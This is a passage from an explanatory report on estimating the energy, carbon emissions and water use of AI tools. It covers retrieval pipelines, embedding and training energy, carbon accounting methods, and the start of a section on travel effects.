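With short keyword queries, the systems that used more energy gave worse results. Of the first ten results, 35% were relevant with keyword search alone, compared with 31% for the combined system and 11% for DeepSeek. The drop to 11% is surprisingly large and may be partly due to the prompt. But it shows that a bigger model does not automatically give a better search, and that a fair test should use the queries people really type.

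### Tools that retrieve passages and then write

*RAGMark* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, shows how long each stage of the process takes. The database held 9.2 million Wikipedia passages, averaging about 215 words, and the generator was Llama 3 8B on an A100. With ten passages per question, the times were roughly:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Embedding the question | 7 ms |
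| Searching the database | 27 ms |
| Reading the question and passages | 322 ms |
| Writing the answer | 204 ms |

The generator took about 94% of the time. But the number of passages affects the generator too, since it has to read them. The next table shows the energy used by the main GPU, which ran every model and held half of the database:

| Set-up | Joules per question |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 30 |
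| Five passages | 87 |
| Ten passages | 158 |
| Ten passages, then reranking | 76 |
| Ten passages, then compression | 86 |
| Ten passages, then both | 53 |

Reranking means that another small model rereads the passages and keeps only the best few. Compression deletes words that seem unimportant. Both steps use energy themselves, but they save much more by shortening what the generator reads. A shorter prompt speeds up prefill and leaves a smaller key-value cache to read for every output token. (The text of *RAGMark* describes compression as the bigger energy saver of the two, but its own measurements show the reverse.)

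The easiest way to save energy is to retrieve fewer passages. Going from ten to five cut energy use by 45%, nearly as much as compression did. It seems to have reduced quality only a little, because the answers stopped getting closer to the reference answers after three passages.

These percentages apply to very short answers. Judging by the time the generator spent writing, most had fewer than about ten tokens. At the 4 joules per token that Verma measured for single requests, a 300-token answer would add about 1,200 joules, and reranking would save only 6% of the total. On a busy server, where writing a token takes far less energy, prompt length would again matter more.

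### When an extra step uses more than it saves

Reranking and compression save energy only if a small model does them. Wu, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Addressing the Sustainable AI Trilemma*, ran these steps with Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 4080 desktop GPU. They divided the energy used per answer token by scores for answer quality. Compared with plain retrieval and generation, reranking multiplied this ratio by 2 to 4, and compression by 5 to 17. Having the model first write an imaginary document to improve the search multiplied it by 12 to 35.

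A formula that they fitted to their measurements explains the difference. With input and output lengths in tokens, the energy in joules was

0.043 × input + 9.1 × output + 0.0005 × input × output.

Suppose the model compresses 1,000 tokens of retrieved text into a summary of 500. Writing the summary takes about 4,850 joules, but the shorter prompt saves only about 47 joules if the final answer has 100 tokens. The compressor in *RAGMark* avoids this problem by marking which words to keep in a single pass instead of generating text.

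### Energy savings and wrong answers

Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026) measured energy and accuracy together in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*. They filled the database of a system from a Dutch software consultancy with about 502,000 passages. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on a desktop GPU, and everything else, including the embedding model, ran on the CPU. Each version of the system answered 2,606 questions in ten runs, and another language model judged the answers. The original system got 23.75% right, which is typical for this model on a deliberately hard set of questions.

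The table shows the changes relative to the original system. The last column follows from the other two.

| Change | Energy | Correct answers | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.78 | −21% | +2% | −22% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.88 | −51% | −71% | +71% |
| Keyword-based reranking | −33% | −11% | −24% |
| Smaller embedding model | −38% | +2% | −39% |
| IVFFlat index | −60% | −32% | −41% |
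| HNSW index | −59% | −22% | −47% |
| Threshold of 0.78 and smaller embedding model | −47% | No significant change | −47% |

The similarity threshold is the score a passage needs before the system passes it to the generator. The original threshold was 0.58, and the average score in a sample of questions was 0.78. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removed mostly unhelpful passages. Raising it to 0.88 halved the system's energy use, mainly because the generator no longer received the information it needed. The share of correct answers fell to about 7%, and energy use per correct answer rose by 71%.

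The two index methods save time by not comparing the question with every vector. IVFFlat sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest ones, while HNSW links similar vectors in a network and follows the links. Both can miss good passages, and both returned fewer passages, which shortened the prompt. Guo and colleagues used only the default settings. More thorough settings would probably recover some accuracy but reduce the saving.

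The HNSW index and the combination in the last row use the same energy per correct answer. But only 18.5% of answers were right with the index, while the combination kept the original accuracy. The combination is clearly the better choice, which the ratio alone does not show.

The smaller embedding model is an exception to the rule that savings come from a shorter prompt. The system retrieved the same number of passages, so the generator processed as much text as before. The saving must have come from the search, which ran on the CPU and compared each question with half a million vectors. The smaller model's vectors have 384 numbers instead of 1,024, so each comparison takes less than half the work. In *RAGMark*, the search ran on GPUs and took only 27 milliseconds, so a smaller embedding model would have saved much less.

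Running time also predicted energy use less well here than in the German study. The threshold of 0.88 saved more energy but less time than the smaller embedding model. When a tool splits its work between a CPU and a GPU with very different power draws, the energy used per second varies from stage to stage.

### Indexing a million documents

Before a search system can answer anything, it has to embed the whole collection. At 0.027 joules per token, the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter embedding model on a busy H100, a million documents of 500 tokens take

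1,000,000 × 500 × 0.027 = 13.5 million joules, or about 3.8 kWh.

This indexing uses as much energy as 12,500 chatbot answers at 0.3 Wh each. It adds 0.004 Wh to each answer if the system gives a million answers in its lifetime, but 3.8 Wh if it gives only a thousand, which is over ten times the energy of the answer itself.

The indexing figure covers only the GPU, whereas the 0.3 Wh per answer includes the rest of the data centre. Multiplying the indexing figure by 1.7 to 2.6, the range used earlier for hosted embedding services, gives 6.4 to 9.8 kWh, or the energy used for about 21,000 to 33,000 answers.

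The comparison also depends on the size of both models. Verma's tests suggest that the small Qwen embedding model uses about 0.7 joules per document in large batches, which would cut the energy for the index to 0.2 kWh, the equivalent of 650 answers. The ten-passage set-up in *RAGMark*, which has a smaller generator, used 158 joules per question on the main GPU, so it could answer about 85,000 questions with the energy that the larger embedding model needs for the index. Hausfather's programming agent, by contrast, used about 150 Wh per prompt, so 25 prompts would match the larger model's index.

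### When embedding is the dearer part

Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so switching to a new model means embedding the whole collection again. Some systems also rebuild their index on a schedule. The table shows how many answers a day it takes for the answers to use as much energy as the embedding, with the 3.8 kWh and 0.3 Wh from the example:

| How often the system embeds the whole collection | Answers per day |
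|---|---|
| Once in five years | 7 |
| Once a year | 34 |
| Once a month | 410 |
| Once a week | 1,800 |
| Every day | 12,500 |

Embedding uses more energy than generation when a tool gives fewer answers than this. A public search tool would easily exceed most of these numbers, but an archive that rebuilt its index every month and had ten users a day would not. Embedding only the documents that have changed usually solves the problem. If 1% of them change in a week, this takes about 38 Wh, as much as 125 answers.

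If a tool runs on its own hardware and is rarely used, the energy it uses while idle can easily exceed both. The idle H100 in Verma's tests drew about 69 watts, or 1.7 kWh a day, so in less than three days it would use more energy than embedding the million documents. A shared service, or a small model on an ordinary computer that is on anyway, would avoid most of this idle use.

Indexing takes far more energy if a language model writes the index. Some systems have a model extract keywords, write summaries or draw a graph of the people and things in each text. In the tests by Wu, Wang and Fan, making vectors used 0.006 to 0.012 joules per token of source text, while writing indexes with a model used 25 to 36 joules. At 25 joules per token, indexing the million documents would take about 3,500 kWh, the same as generating 11.6 million answers. Batching on a large server would reduce this considerably,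 but it would probably still take more energy than making vectors.

Despite the energy they used, the written indexes were not much more accurate. On the largest collection, the published ratios imply accuracy scores of about 80 out of 100 for the graph and 77 for the vectors. On questions about everyday conversations, the graph scored lower, at about 35 compared with 56 for the vectors.

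## Adding the energy of training

The estimates so far exclude the energy used to train the model. A full estimate adds part of that energy to each use of the tool. The amount depends on how much energy the training took, whether several models share that training, and how often people use the model.

### Two ways to estimate training energy

Some developers report how many processors they used and for how long. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives the usual formula for converting these figures to energy:

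Energy = processors × hours × average power per processor × PUE

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, describe how they trained K2-65B, an open text generator with 65 billion parameters. They used 480 A100 processors for about 100 days, at an average of 0.34 kilowatts each and a PUE of 1.1:

480 × 2,400 × 0.34 × 1.1 = 430,848 kWh, or 430.8 megawatt-hours (MWh).

This leaves out the rest of each server. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies processor energy by 1.74 to include servers and other computing equipment, which would raise the K2 figure to about 750 MWh.

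If nobody has published the processor-hours, the number of operations can take their place. Training takes about 6N operations per token, so

Energy = 6 × parameters × training tokens / operations per joule × PUE.

K2-65B was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in its main training stage, which took 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.46 × 10²³ operations. The processors used 392 MWh, or 1.41 trillion joules, excluding data center overhead (PUE). That is about 0.39 trillion operations per joule, half the efficiency calculated from the A100's data sheet.

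That efficiency also gives a reasonable estimate for Apertus, an open Swiss text generator with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) before PUE. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 5 GWh for a realistic run with interruptions. The main run's roughly 6 million processor-hours come to 3.4 GWh at the stated 560 watts per processor, but that count leaves out failures and downtime.

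Using the data sheet's speed instead can make the estimate far too low. *Carbontracker* (2020) assumed that the processors ran at full rated speed and estimated 189 MWh for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. The report *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) lists 1,287 MWh for the same model. If the higher figure is right, processors drawing the power that *Carbontracker* assumed would have run at only about 15% of their rated speed.

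### What it takes to train an embedding model

Few developers of embedding models publish energy figures, but *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) gives the training times for a text embedding model with 137 million parameters, trained from scratch on one server with eight H100s. Learning to fill in hidden words took four days, learning from pairs of related texts took three and a half, and a final round on better data took one hour, for a total of 1,448 processor-hours. At 700 watts per H100, the maximum, and a PUE of 1.1, the training used at most 1.1 MWh, not counting the rest of the server.

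Google has not published processor-hours for EmbeddingGemma, but *EmbeddingGemma* gives the model's parameter count (308 million) and number of training tokens (2.1 trillion). With K2's efficiency and PUE, the operations formula gives about 3 MWh. This is probably too high because the parameter count includes the vocabulary table. It is also uncertain because Google's chips may be more or less efficient than an A100.

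*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports a measured running time and an energy figure for CAPI, a model that turns images into vectors. The table compares such models with text generators. The energy figure for Llama 4 is based on the processor-hours in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), with an assumed 700 watts per processor and an assumed PUE of 1.08. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) makes the same assumptions for Llama 3.1.

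| Model | Processor-hours | Energy of the final training |
|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed | 1,448 (H100) | 1.1 MWh |
| CAPI (images) | 5,763 (A100) | 2.7 MWh |
| EmbeddingGemma | Not published | About 3 MWh, without the Gemma 3 model it started from |
| K2-65B | 1.15 million (A100) | 431 MWh |
| Llama 4, two models | 7.38 million (H100) | 5,600 MWh |
| Llama 3.1, three models | 39.3 million (H100) | 30,000 MWh |

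Training the Llama 3.1 models took about 27,000 times as much energy as training Nomic Embed. Most of that gap comes from model size and the amount of training text. Training an embedding model with 8 billion parameters from scratch would also take a lot of energy.

The figures for embedding models can also leave out the energy other models use to generate training data. Zhang and colleagues used a generative Qwen3 model to write pairs of texts for training their embedding models. If a generator with 32 billion parameters wrote 100 million pairs of 200 tokens each, at the 0.30 joules per token that Verma measured in batches of 64, it would use 1.7 MWh, more than the entire training of Nomic Embed.

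### Who should be charged for inherited pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Many embedding models are adapted from a text generator that has already been pretrained, so their developers use energy only for the adaptation. The estimate for EmbeddingGemma depends heavily on whether pretraining is counted. Only 334 billion of its 2.1 trillion training tokens belong to the two stages that train it to make embeddings, which would take about 0.5 MWh. That figure isn't directly comparable with Nomic Embed's 1.1 MWh, which includes pretraining.

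Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI used 315 MWh to train the shared base of the 7-billion-parameter models in Olmo 3, its family of open text generators. The institute then made two models from that base, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Suppose another developer turns the same base into an embedding model using 5 MWh, about as much as the institute used to turn it into the instruction model.

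| Share of the base charged to the embedding model | Total | Per text, over 1 billion texts | Per text, over 100 billion texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 MWh | 0.005 Wh | 0.00005 Wh |
| One third | 110 MWh | 0.11 Wh | 0.0011 Wh |
| All | 320 MWh | 0.32 Wh | 0.0032 Wh |

The high estimate for embedding a 500-token text with a model of about this size was 0.01 Wh. If the model embeds a billion texts, training adds between 0.5 and 32 times the energy of use, depending on the rule. If it embeds 100 billion, training adds only about a third of the energy of use, even under the strictest rule.

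Counting the base model's full training energy toward every model doesn't work for totals, because it would count the same 315 MWh three times. It is common to count none of it. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), a survey of training runs, counts only the fine-tuning for some models built on others. *GemMaroc* (2025) does the same when it compares its 48 processor-hours of training in Moroccan Arabic with an estimated 3,410 for another model. Such comparisons are fair when both models start from similar bases, but not when one developer did the pretraining and the other started from a pretrained model.

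The inherited training also clearly improves the result. In a test by EmbeddingGemma's developers, a version that started from Gemma 3 scored 59.7 on a multilingual benchmark, while one that started from random numbers scored 45.2. Longer training might have narrowed the gap but would have used more energy.

The best rule for reporting is to assign each derived model a share of the base model's training energy, ideally in proportion to how much people use each model. But nobody knows all the models derived from an open model, and each new one reduces the share of the others. A report should therefore list the base model's training energy separately, as Morrison and colleagues do, so that readers can apply their own rule.

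### Failed runs and experiments

The 430.8 MWh for K2-65B covers a single successful run. During training there were two long "loss spikes", in which the model's prediction error rose sharply and its performance suffered, so Liu and colleagues went back to an earlier saved version and repeated part of the training. The spikes added 129.3 MWh, or 30%, and fine-tuning took another 10.8 MWh, for a total of 571 MWh.

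Experiments can add far more. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted the tests of settings and data, the failed runs, and the computing that produced training data. This is the whole project, with the last two energy figures worked out from the published emissions:

| Part of the project | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1,947 MWh | 16% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 8,300 MWh | 68% |
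| Generating training data | 2,030 MWh | 17% |

Reporting only the final runs would have left out five sixths of the energy. Experiments and failed runs made up 82% of the processor-hours, not counting data generation. The share was about half in an earlier accounting by some of the same researchers, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each needs its own experiments. The pattern may hold at large companies too. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that final runs account for 10 to 23% of research computing budgets at three of them.

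Multiplying every training figure by five would be risky, though, because projects vary in how much experimentation they need. The whole CAPI project used 3.75 million processor-hours, about 650 times as many as the final run. A developer who follows a published recipe, as Nussbaum and colleagues invite others to do, may need hardly any experiments.

Reasoning models need an extra correction because the 6N formula doesn't cover all of their training. They learn partly by generating practice answers, which a program then checks. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, these answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Training the reasoning version from the shared base model took 98 MWh, 17 times the 5.7 MWh for the instruction version. Generating the practice answers used 87% of the 98 MWh. That total is still small compared with the 1,515 MWh for the base model.

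### Spreading the energy over all uses

Dividing the training energy by the number of uses gives the amount to add to each one. For the 430.8 MWh of K2-65B:

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Training energy per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 431 Wh |
| 1 billion | 0.43 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.004 Wh |

At 0.3 Wh per answer, the total energy used for answers exceeds the energy used for training after about 1.4 billion answers. A service with a billion queries a day would reach that point in a day and a half. If training took 30 GWh, as for the Llama 3.1 models, it would take 100 days. A research model that few people use may never reach that point.

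An embedding model takes much less energy to train than a text generation model, but it also takes much less per use. At the low estimate of 0.0003 Wh per text, Nomic Embed would have to process about 3.7 billion texts before using it took more energy than the 1.1 MWh of training. K2-65B needs fewer uses to reach that point. Nomic Embed had been downloaded over 14 million times when Nussbaum and colleagues wrote, so about 260 texts per download would reach the total, although some downloads are surely repeats.

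### The split between training and use

Outsiders rarely know how many answers a commercial model gives, but they can use a company's overall split of energy between training and use as a rough substitute. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Facebook's AI researchers, who put experiments at 10%, training at 20% and use at 70%. On those figures, training and experiments add 0.43 Wh to every watt-hour of use. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) repeats an Amazon Web Services figure of nearly 90% for use, which would add only about 0.11 Wh.

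Neither figure is very good evidence for a chatbot in late 2026. The Facebook split covers many kinds of AI, including recommendation systems, and predates the boom in chatbots. The Amazon figure comes from a company that sells computing, and the review gives no details of how Amazon got it. Adding 10 to 45% is a reasonable guess for a widely used product, but the right figure could be much higher for a company that spends heavily on research or replaces its models every few months.

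### When past training should not count

Someone choosing between two existing tools should usually ignore the energy of training them, because it has already been used. A city office that sorts complaints with Nomic Embed instead of K2-65B saves only the difference in energy between running the two models, not 430 MWh of training energy.

Training does count when deciding whether to train a new model. In the German test of sorting public submissions, the embedding classifier used about 104 joules less per text than Qwen 2.5 7B. At that rate, an office that trained its own version of Nomic Embed would have to sort about 39 million texts to save the 1.1 MWh used in training. If it used the existing model instead, it would save energy from the first text. *LLaMA* (2023) makes a similar argument for releasing models openly, since others can then use them without repeating the training.

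A commercial service is harder to assess because use today may lead to more training later. Customers provide revenue, and growing demand gives a company a reason to build the next model. Suppose that training and experiments take 0.43 Wh for every watt-hour of use, and that a 10% increase in use leads the company to do 5% more training. Each extra watt-hour of use then causes about 0.21 Wh of future training. If the company would have trained the same models anyway, the figure is zero. Nobody has measured how much use affects later training, so it is better to show the result with and without the future training. Past training still belongs in a report on an industry's total energy use, which covers who used the energy rather than what a new decision will change.

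### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document energy consumption since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those who don't know a model's consumption may estimate it from the computing resources they used, much as the 6N formula does. Developers have to hand over the documentation only when the EU's AI Office asks for it.

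The duty has large gaps. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. K2-65B is above that threshold, but its open licence would probably exempt it. EmbeddingGemma is far below it, at about 4 × 10²¹, and generates none of those outputs, so the duty is unlikely to cover most embedding models. Under the same guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the duty only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, it has to document only its own changes, so it doesn't have to count the energy of the original pretraining.

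## Converting electricity into carbon emissions and water use

The effect of an AI tool on the climate depends on the power plants that supply it as well as on how much energy it uses. Carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, links the two:

Emissions = processor energy × server factor × PUE × carbon intensity + share of hardware manufacture

The million documents in the indexing example need about 3.8 kWh of processor energy. Epoch AI multiplies processor power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in the US. Applying both factors brings the electricity to 7.9 kWh. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reports a US average carbon intensity of about 370 grams per kWh in 2023. At that rate, the electricity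 causes 2.9 kg of emissions.

Analysts disagree most about carbon intensity. For the same kilowatt-hour, they may reasonably assume less than 100 grams of carbon emissions or more than 600.

### Local grid or purchased power

Under the most widely used accounting standard, companies have to report the emissions from their electricity in two ways, both defined in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method uses the company's electricity contracts, so a company that buys enough wind or solar power can report near-zero emissions even if the power plants around its data centres burn gas.

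Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams per kWh. Subtracting 251 grams for its purchases of clean power gives a market-based figure of 94. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure when they reported that a median Gemini prompt causes 0.03 grams of CO2e. (CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) The table converts the prompt's 0.24 Wh to emissions using three different carbon intensities. The last is the default in CLEER, the Sustainable AI Group's method for closed models, and is for a data centre that runs on its own gas generators.

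| Carbon intensity | Grams per kWh | Electricity only | With hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based | 94 | 0.023 g | 0.03 g |
| Google, location-based | 345 | 0.083 g | 0.09 g |
| On-site gas, CLEER's default | 640 | 0.154 g | 0.16 g |

Google estimates that hardware accounts for 0.010 grams per prompt, so its published 0.03 grams should be compared with 0.16 grams rather than 0.15. CLEER's totals also include data centre construction. At CLEER's default PUE of 1.45, the electricity alone would cause about 0.20 grams of emissions.

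These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 0.03-gram figure accounts for the clean electricity Google has bought, and the 0.16-gram figure estimates the emissions from the same prompt at a data centre powered by gas.

The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also affects trends. Google reports that market-based electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Most of this came from a 33-fold drop in energy per prompt, and the rest from a 30% drop in the market-based carbon intensity of electricity. The location-based intensity fell by only 6%, so emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold under that method.

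A company-wide average also hides large regional differences. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* shows that Alphabet, Google's parent company, matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable power over 2025 but still had market-based emissions of 2.8 million tonnes, compared with 15.1 million by the location-based method. Its renewable power purchases cut reported emissions by 93% in North America but only 16% in Asia Pacific, so a prompt answered in Singapore may have a much higher market-based footprint than one answered in Iowa.

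Critics of the market-based method object that a company can use certificates from a sunny June afternoon to cover electricity it uses on a December night. GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match their purchases to their consumption hour by hour, using power that could plausibly reach them. Only 22% of respondents to the consultation strongly favoured hourly matching, the news site Trellis reported. In July 2026 the standard's board asked for more work on several alternatives. The next consultation is unlikely before the second quarter of 2027, according to *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026).

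Until the rules change, the location-based method is better for comparing tools from different companies, because it doesn't lower a company's reported emissions for buying certificates that may not have changed what any power plant did. A full footprint report should show both location-based and market-based figures.

### Average and marginal intensity

The location-based method assigns each customer a share of a grid's emissions using average intensity, which is the grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. Marginal intensity is the change in emissions when demand rises or falls by one unit. The two can differ widely because nuclear plants and wind farms usually already produce as much as they can, so gas and coal plants run harder to meet extra demand.

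Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, modelled average carbon emissions and the emissions caused by extra demand for PJM, the largest grid operator in the US, whose territory includes the data centres of Northern Virginia. In January 2025, the average was 350 grams per kWh, but an extra load of 100 megawatts caused 650 grams per additional kWh. On these figures, a 0.24 Wh prompt has a footprint of 0.08 grams at the average rate, or 0.16 grams if it is counted as extra demand.

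The real gap between marginal and average intensity is probably smaller. The model leaves out transmission limits, and in it coal plants respond to extra demand in nearly half of all hours, but in PJM's data for a site in Northern Virginia, coal plants did so only 21% of the time in January. Weighting PJM's categories by typical emission rates gives a marginal intensity of roughly 500 grams, still well above the average.

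(Guidi and colleagues put PJM's average much higher, at 535 grams, but their own fuel shares don't support this. With 13.8% coal and 45.5% gas, the typical emission rates that Shi and Yan list give about 300 grams, and even rates near the top of the range give only about 410. Their finding that large US data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average is therefore doubtful.)

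Average intensity suits a footprint report because all customers' shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. Marginal figures don't add up to that total. In one simulated grid that Shi and Yan cite, using them for accounting assigned customers more than twice the emissions that the power plants produced. Electricity Maps' *About marginal emissions* notes that the accounting standard forbids marginal factors in location-based reports.

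Marginal intensity suits decisions because it estimates how emissions would change. Which marginal rate to use depends on how long the change in demand lasts. For a single batch of documents, it is reasonable to use the short-run rate, which treats the set of power plants as fixed and counts emissions from those that would run more. A tool that an office will use for ten years adds lasting demand, which influences which plants companies build and close. The long-run rate includes these effects. *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) found that the long-run rate predicted changes in emissions better than either the short-run rate or the average. In US projections by NREL, the national laboratory where Gagnon and Cole worked, the long-run rate is typically lower than the short-run rate, partly because many of the new plants are wind and solar.

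### Why forecasts of marginal effects are disputed

Nobody can measure marginal emissions directly, because they depend on what power plants would have done without the extra demand. Wiesner and Kao (2025) object that the estimates come from opaque models that outsiders can't verify (*Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*). They want grid operators to publish how much surplus power is available instead, which would also tell customers how much they can use before another plant has to start.

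The models can give opposite advice. Lavalley, in *The challenges of validating marginal signals*, compared estimates from several providers for the PJM grid on 1 January 2024. Suppose that someone had moved the 7.9 kWh job of embedding a million documents from 3 am to 5 pm that day:

- PJM's marginal rates imply a saving of 3.6 kg of carbon dioxide.
- Figures from the data company Singularity, based on a different PJM dataset, imply an increase of 1.5 kg.
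- WattTime's estimates imply almost no difference.

Lavalley was writing for Electricity Maps, which sells data on average intensity and stopped offering marginal data in 2025. WattTime, which provides marginal estimates, views them more favourably. It argues in *The emissions risks of AI data center buildout* that building data centres on grids with lower marginal rates could cut the emissions they cause by up to half.

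Even a correct marginal rate may apply only to a small change in demand. In one hour that Shi and Yan describe, a coal unit emitting 960 grams per kWh would have met extra demand first, but it had only 47.5 megawatts to spare. A cleaner gas unit would have supplied the rest of a 100-megawatt increase, for an overall rate of 660 grams per kWh. Using the coal unit's rate for the whole increase would have overstated the emissions by 45%. This matters for a large data centre but hardly at all for an office with a few thousand documents.

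Such errors partly cancel out over many hours and places. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) simulated adding a 200-megawatt load at 1,000 random combinations of place and hour. The total increase in emissions was 114% of what the marginal rates predicted. That is accurate enough for choosing where to build, at least in a simulation where the rates are known, but it is much weaker support for using the rates to choose between 3 am and 5 pm on a particular day.

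### Making the hardware

Google's manufacturing figure of 0.010 grams per prompt covers its AI chips and the processors and memory around them, and includes a small amount of direct emissions. Dividing it by the 0.24 Wh used per prompt gives about 42 grams per kWh. This rate can be used to estimate manufacturing emissions for services that run on similar hardware but have no published data, although equipment that is often idle would have a higher rate. For the million documents, this rate adds 0.3 kg to the 2.9 kg from electricity.

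Hardware makes up about 30% of Google's market-based emissions per prompt but only 11% of its location-based emissions, because the market-based method counts lower emissions from electricity.

Manufacturing matters much more for the company as a whole than for a single prompt. Alphabet's emissions from servers, buildings and other capital goods, including a small amount from customers' use of its devices, came to about 9 million tonnes in 2025, more than three times its market-based emissions from electricity. One reason for the difference is that a company reports the emissions from making a server in the year it buys the server, while an estimate per prompt spreads them over the server's lifetime. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports far more manufacturing emissions than its current prompts account for.

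Alphabet's total emissions rose 18% in 2025, largely because of AI hardware, while its emissions from electricity fell 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). A company's emissions per prompt can fall steeply in the same year that its total emissions rise.

### Water

Elsworth and colleagues estimate water use by multiplying a prompt's energy, excluding data centre overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh. For the median prompt, this gives 0.22 Wh × 1.15 l/kWh = 0.25 ml, or 0.26 ml with unrounded inputs. The estimate includes water lost in cooling Google's data centres but excludes water used by power plants and chip factories.

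The power plants that supply data centres probably withdraw far more water than the data centres themselves. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres were responsible for withdrawing about 5,500 billion litres in 2023 and consuming about 560 billion, meaning that this water didn't return to its source, usually because it evaporated. Google's data centres consume about 80% of the water they withdraw. If others are similar, cooling on site can account for at most 700 billion of the 5,500 billion litres withdrawn, even if all the consumption happened there. Most of the rest must pass through power plants, many of which return nearly all their cooling water to a river or the sea.

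The amount of water used to generate a prompt's electricity depends on the type of power plant, since wind and solar need almost none. At an illustrative 2 litres per kWh, generating 0.24 Wh would use 0.48 ml, raising the prompt's total from 0.26 ml to 0.74 ml.

Mistral reported a much higher figure, 45 ml for a 400-token answer. At Google's rate for cooling, that much water would correspond to about 39 Wh of computing. This is more than a hundred times the usual estimates for a short answer, so cooling can't plausibly explain the gap. Mistral's figure comes from a life cycle assessment, so it probably includes a lot of water used elsewhere, such as in making the hardware.

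Cooling methods also vary. Evaporating water uses less electricity than cooling by air alone, so a data centre may have low water use and a high PUE, or the reverse. Amazon reported using 0.12 litres of water per kWh for 2025, about a tenth of Google's figure, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*, though the two companies may define the measure differently. The local water supply matters more than total water use, and Google says its new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling.

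### What conversion does to a comparison

Suppose a company runs an embedding model and a text generator on the same chips in the same building. Embedding a text takes 0.01 Wh and writing an answer takes 0.24 Wh, a ratio of 24. Both tools have the same PUE, carbon intensity and cooling, so these factors don't change the ratio.

The hardware share changes it slightly, because that share depends on how long a request occupies the processor. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, the processor drew about half as much power when the model also wrote text, so a watt-hour of generation took about twice as long as a watt-hour of reading. If generation accounts for 42 grams of manufacturing emissions per kWh, embedding accounts for about 21:

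| | Embedding | Generation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 24 |
| Emissions, location-based | 0.0037 g | 0.093 g | 25 |
| Emissions, market-based | 0.0012 g | 0.033 g | 28 |
| Water for cooling | 0.011 ml | 0.25 ml | 24 |

If two tools run in different places, the ratio of their emissions can be very different from the ratio of their electricity use. Rottenberg and colleagues list two text generators of nearly the same size, BLOOM and OPT. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh, a third more than the 324 MWh for OPT. But BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear, so its emissions were only 57 grams per kWh, compared with 231 grams for OPT. In total, training BLOOM caused about 25 tonnes of emissions, and training OPT caused about 70.

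A tool that uses less energy than its rival can still cause more emissions if its electricity is more carbon-intensive. If it uses 20% less energy, this happens once its electricity is over 25% more carbon-intensive. With a 24-fold energy advantage, the embedding model's electricity would have to be over 24 times as carbon-intensive as the generator's. Even if the embedding model used electricity from on-site gas at 640 grams per kWh and the generator used BLOOM's at 57, embedding a text would cause less than half the electricity emissions of writing an answer.

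These are average intensities, so they are suitable for comparing footprints. Someone deciding where to run a tool needs to know which power plants would meet the extra demand, because a grid with a low average may still use gas to meet it.

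## Estimating the travel that an AI tool replaces or causes

An AI tool can change emissions outside data centres by replacing a trip or prompting one. A live translator might let an engineer settle a problem with a foreign supplier by video call instead of visiting. A tool that introduces researchers with similar interests might lead two of them to fly to meet each other. An analyst estimating these effects has to work out what people would have done without the tool (the counterfactual).

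### The calculation

1. State the counterfactual. Without the translator, the engineer might have flown to the supplier. But the engineer might also have hired an interpreter, muddled through in English or dropped the matter, and in those cases the tool saves no flight.
2. Estimate how much the tool changes the probability of the trip.
3. Multiply that change by the emissions of the trip.
4. Add the rebound effect, such as another trip that the company pays for with the money it saved.
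5. Add the emissions of the tool and of whatever replaces the trip.

As a formula:

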